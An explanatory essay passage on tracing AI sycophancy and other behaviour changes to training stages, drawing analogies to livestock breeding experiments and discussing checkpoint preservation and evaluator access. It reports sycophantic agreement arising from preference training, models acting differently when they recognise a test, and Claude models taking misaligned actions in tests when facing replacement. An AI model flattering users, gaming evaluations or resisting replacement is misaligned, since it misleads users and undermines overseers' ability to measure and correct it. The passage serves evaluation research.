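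### Flattery from neutral data

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), another study of OLMo 3, reports that the model's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled during preference training and then stayed stable. Yang and colleagues found rises of only two to four points at the same stage in the same model. Their fine-tuned OLMo 3 already scored about 80% on two of the tests, which is too high to double, so the choice of test may explain much of the disagreement.

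OLMo 3's developers trained it on pairs of responses, making the chosen one more likely and the rejected one less likely. In most pairs, a strong model had written the chosen response and a much weaker model the rejected one. In the rest, a GPT model had judged which response was better. The researchers repeated the training with each kind of pair separately. The strong-and-weak pairs produced more sycophancy than the full dataset, while the judged pairs produced less than half of that dataset's effect.

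Preference data can make a model sycophantic even when few of the responses are flattering. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) describes a search for a sycophantic signal in OLMo 3's preference data. Researchers had an AI judge label the responses and removed 30,000 pairs flagged by an internal probe. Neither method located the signal, and removing the pairs reduced sycophancy only slightly. One proposed explanation is that the model learns the relative difference between the chosen and rejected responses, including differences that aren't obvious in any single pair.

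The developers chose responses for quality, and sycophancy came with it, which looks a lot like selection for one trait carrying another along. The study of neutral data found that a model's later sycophancy could be predicted from the ratio between the sycophancy rates of the two models that wrote the pairs. That ratio resembles the selection differential in the breeder's equation. The resemblance is an inference, but it suggests that developers could measure unwanted traits in both source models before training, instead of searching the data for bad examples.

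### Changes that nobody thought to test

Researchers can also look for differences between models without naming a behaviour in advance, which might help them find harms that nobody expects. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) describes giving two models the same 1,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. Another language model lists the differences between each pair of responses, and software groups those that recur. An evaluator could then write a proper test for any pattern that looks harmful. The method can find only behaviours that ordinary prompts bring out, so it could miss rare ones.

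*BehaviorBox* (2025) compared how well base and post-trained models predict different kinds of text. Post-training made the Llama 2 and OLMo models worse at predicting text overall. But the post-trained Llama was better on 17 of the 26 kinds of text where the two Llama versions clearly differed, and both post-trained models improved on conversational phrases. A single average would have hidden these gains, much as an overall assessment of broilers' immunity would hide their stronger T-cell response.

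Evaluators can also study a model's internal activity. Yang and colleagues compared this activity on 450 of the opinion questions when the answer agreed with the user and when it disagreed. The difference gave them a direction associated with sycophancy, and adding or subtracting it made the model more or less sycophantic. They then measured how strongly each training dataset activated this direction. In two of the three model families, fine-tuning and preference data activated it about equally on average, but there was far more fine-tuning data. In all three, the four datasets with the strongest activation came from fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues warn that this doesn't prove the data caused the behaviour.

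Swapping parts between checkpoints is a more direct test. *Represented but misread* (2026) describes two ways to do it. In activation patching, researchers run both models on a prompt and replace some of the post-trained model's internal states with the base model's. If the old behaviour returns, the replaced states help produce the new one. In model stitching, researchers join the lower layers of one checkpoint to the upper layers of another. The French pig researchers similarly exchanged piglets between old and modern sows, but AI researchers can make the exchange at any layer and repeat it with the same model. Loos and Eberle found that swapping stored states transferred fine-tuned behaviour mainly through the system prompt and the markers that structure a conversation, rather than through the user's words.

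### What is easier than with animals

Copies of a checkpoint are identical and don't reproduce, so they can't drift or adapt to the place that keeps them. Evaluators can run the same checkpoint with every prompt and scaffold, whereas a chicken can grow up on only one diet. Tests are also easy to repeat. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) tested 13 checkpoints on 1,140 questions from one exam dataset, with 81 versions of each question, which comes to more than 92,000 prompts per checkpoint, not counting any longer conversations.

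Testing one model on many prompts gives a precise estimate for that model, but not for the training method that produced it. A second model trained by the same recipe might behave differently. The French researchers faced a similar limit with their 17 old boars. Testing several independently trained models helps more than adding prompts. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) covers 741 checkpoints from 30 lineages, 504 of them saved during pretraining, which makes it possible to check whether a pattern recurs across lineages.

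Evaluators still have to rerun the old model rather than copy its published score. Anthropic notes that its figures for previous models differ from those in earlier system cards because it keeps updating its evaluations. Like a 1959 body weight from another barn, an old score is useful only as a check on new measurements.

### What is harder than with animals

A base model may fail a test simply because it doesn't follow instructions. Some of the base models that Yang and colleagues tested invented new questions instead of answering. The researchers discarded incoherent output and, for the advice test, replaced the usual chat format with a plain question-and-answer format. The remaining responses may not represent the base models well, and a difference caused by the format can look like an effect of training.

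This may be why studies disagree about whether post-training makes models more likely to give in to pressure. Yang and colleagues found that base models abandoned correct answers more often than their post-trained versions did. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* cites an anonymous 2026 study that found the opposite when the user merely challenged the answer. Yang's test used more elaborate rebuttals, which escalated from simple disagreement to claims of authority, reasons and citations.

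A better test format can make a base model easier to use as a baseline. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* supplies the assistant's first verdict on a moral question, so a base model doesn't have to produce one. The user then states an opinion, challenges the verdict or adds a neutral line. The neutral line is a control that shows how often the verdict would change without pressure. Each case also runs with both possible verdicts, which helps separate yielding to the user from a preference for one answer.

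A recent base model can pick up habits from its training data that post-training gave an earlier model. Anthropic trained Fable 5.1 partly on synthetic data from other models, and web pages now contain a lot of chatbot text. Comparing a base model with its post-trained version would then understate the total effect of post-training across generations of models, just as a control flock would understate the effect of breeding if modern roosters kept mating with its hens. A base model from before chatbots became common would avoid some of this problem, but it would differ from a modern model in many other ways.

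Two models with similar names may also have no common ancestor, because a company may train its next model from scratch with new data and a new design. Fine-tuned OLMo 3, by contrast, descends directly from its base, so the difference between them comes from a known stage of training. Comparing Opus 4.1 with Opus 4.5 shows whether users got a better product, but outsiders can't trace the difference to a particular change without knowing how Anthropic made each model. Leghorns were a poor baseline for broilers' leg disease for a similar reason.

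Unlike a chicken, a model may behave differently because it has recognised a test. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the LessWrong contributor cheema (2026) cites Anthropic's figures for the share of behavioural tests in which signs of this awareness appeared to shape what the model did, which was 43% for Claude Mythos 5.2 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. As a hypothetical example, if both models misbehaved in 10% of cases when they didn't recognise a test and never when they did, the older model would misbehave in 6.5% of tests and the newer one in 5.7%, an apparent improvement with no change in ordinary use. The real effect could be in either direction, and cheema complains that Anthropic hardly estimates its direction or size.

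A model's safeguards can affect outside tests, and testers may not even be testing the weights they think they are. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 answered 93% of a set of graduate-level science questions correctly, but only 56% when testers counted refusals triggered by its safeguards as failures. The first score is useful for measuring what the model can do and the second for measuring what customers get, but only the first is a sound basis for judging what training changed. On another benchmark, the safeguards passed some tasks to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so the score reflects a mixture of the two models, as if some birds in a modern flock came from an older strain.

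### Who keeps the old models, and who may test them

Most research on training stages relies on public archives. The developers of OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3 released their training recipes and much of their data along with the checkpoints, so Yang and colleagues could look for causes as well as differences. The record for Tülu 3 is incomplete, however, because it starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 base model, whose pretraining data is not public.

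Companies with closed models have begun to preserve them too. Haggstrom's *On model weight preservation* quotes Anthropic's commitment to keep the weights of all publicly released models, and of models in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) gives several reasons, including evidence that some Claude models took misaligned actions in tests when they faced replacement. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026, and *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* lists limits on research among the drawbacks of retiring a model.

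This commitment protects finished models. To find out which stage of training caused a harm, evaluators would also need the base model and a checkpoint from the end of each stage. Anthropic takes snapshots during training, but the commitment as quoted doesn't cover them. An archive should also include the system prompts, tools and scaffolds of the time, because researchers can't run an old model under old conditions without them. These recommendations are inferences from the livestock design. The broiler researchers could test the interaction between strain and feed only because they had both the 1957 strain and the 1957 feed recipe.

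Outside evaluators have also pressed for earlier access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final checkpoint misses dangers that arise while a company is using a model internally. It cites a 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, that arose well before the final checkpoint. Apollo proposes giving evaluators the same access employees have.

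Companies have partly accepted this. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic had some outside evaluators test versions with and without the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests, which gave them a baseline for one part of post-training. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR staff were getting employee-like access. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November, but *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that chief executive Sam Altman had pledged.

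Evaluators with broad access could examine a model at earlier stages of its development and, as a separate test, compare it with its predecessor, provided the company has kept the right checkpoints and will run them. Anthropic says that the cost and complexity of keeping models available to the public rise roughly in proportion to the number of models. Evaluators don't need a public service, though. They could have an old model restored for a few weeks when a new one is ready, much as the French researchers kept the archived semen frozen until they had an experiment to run.
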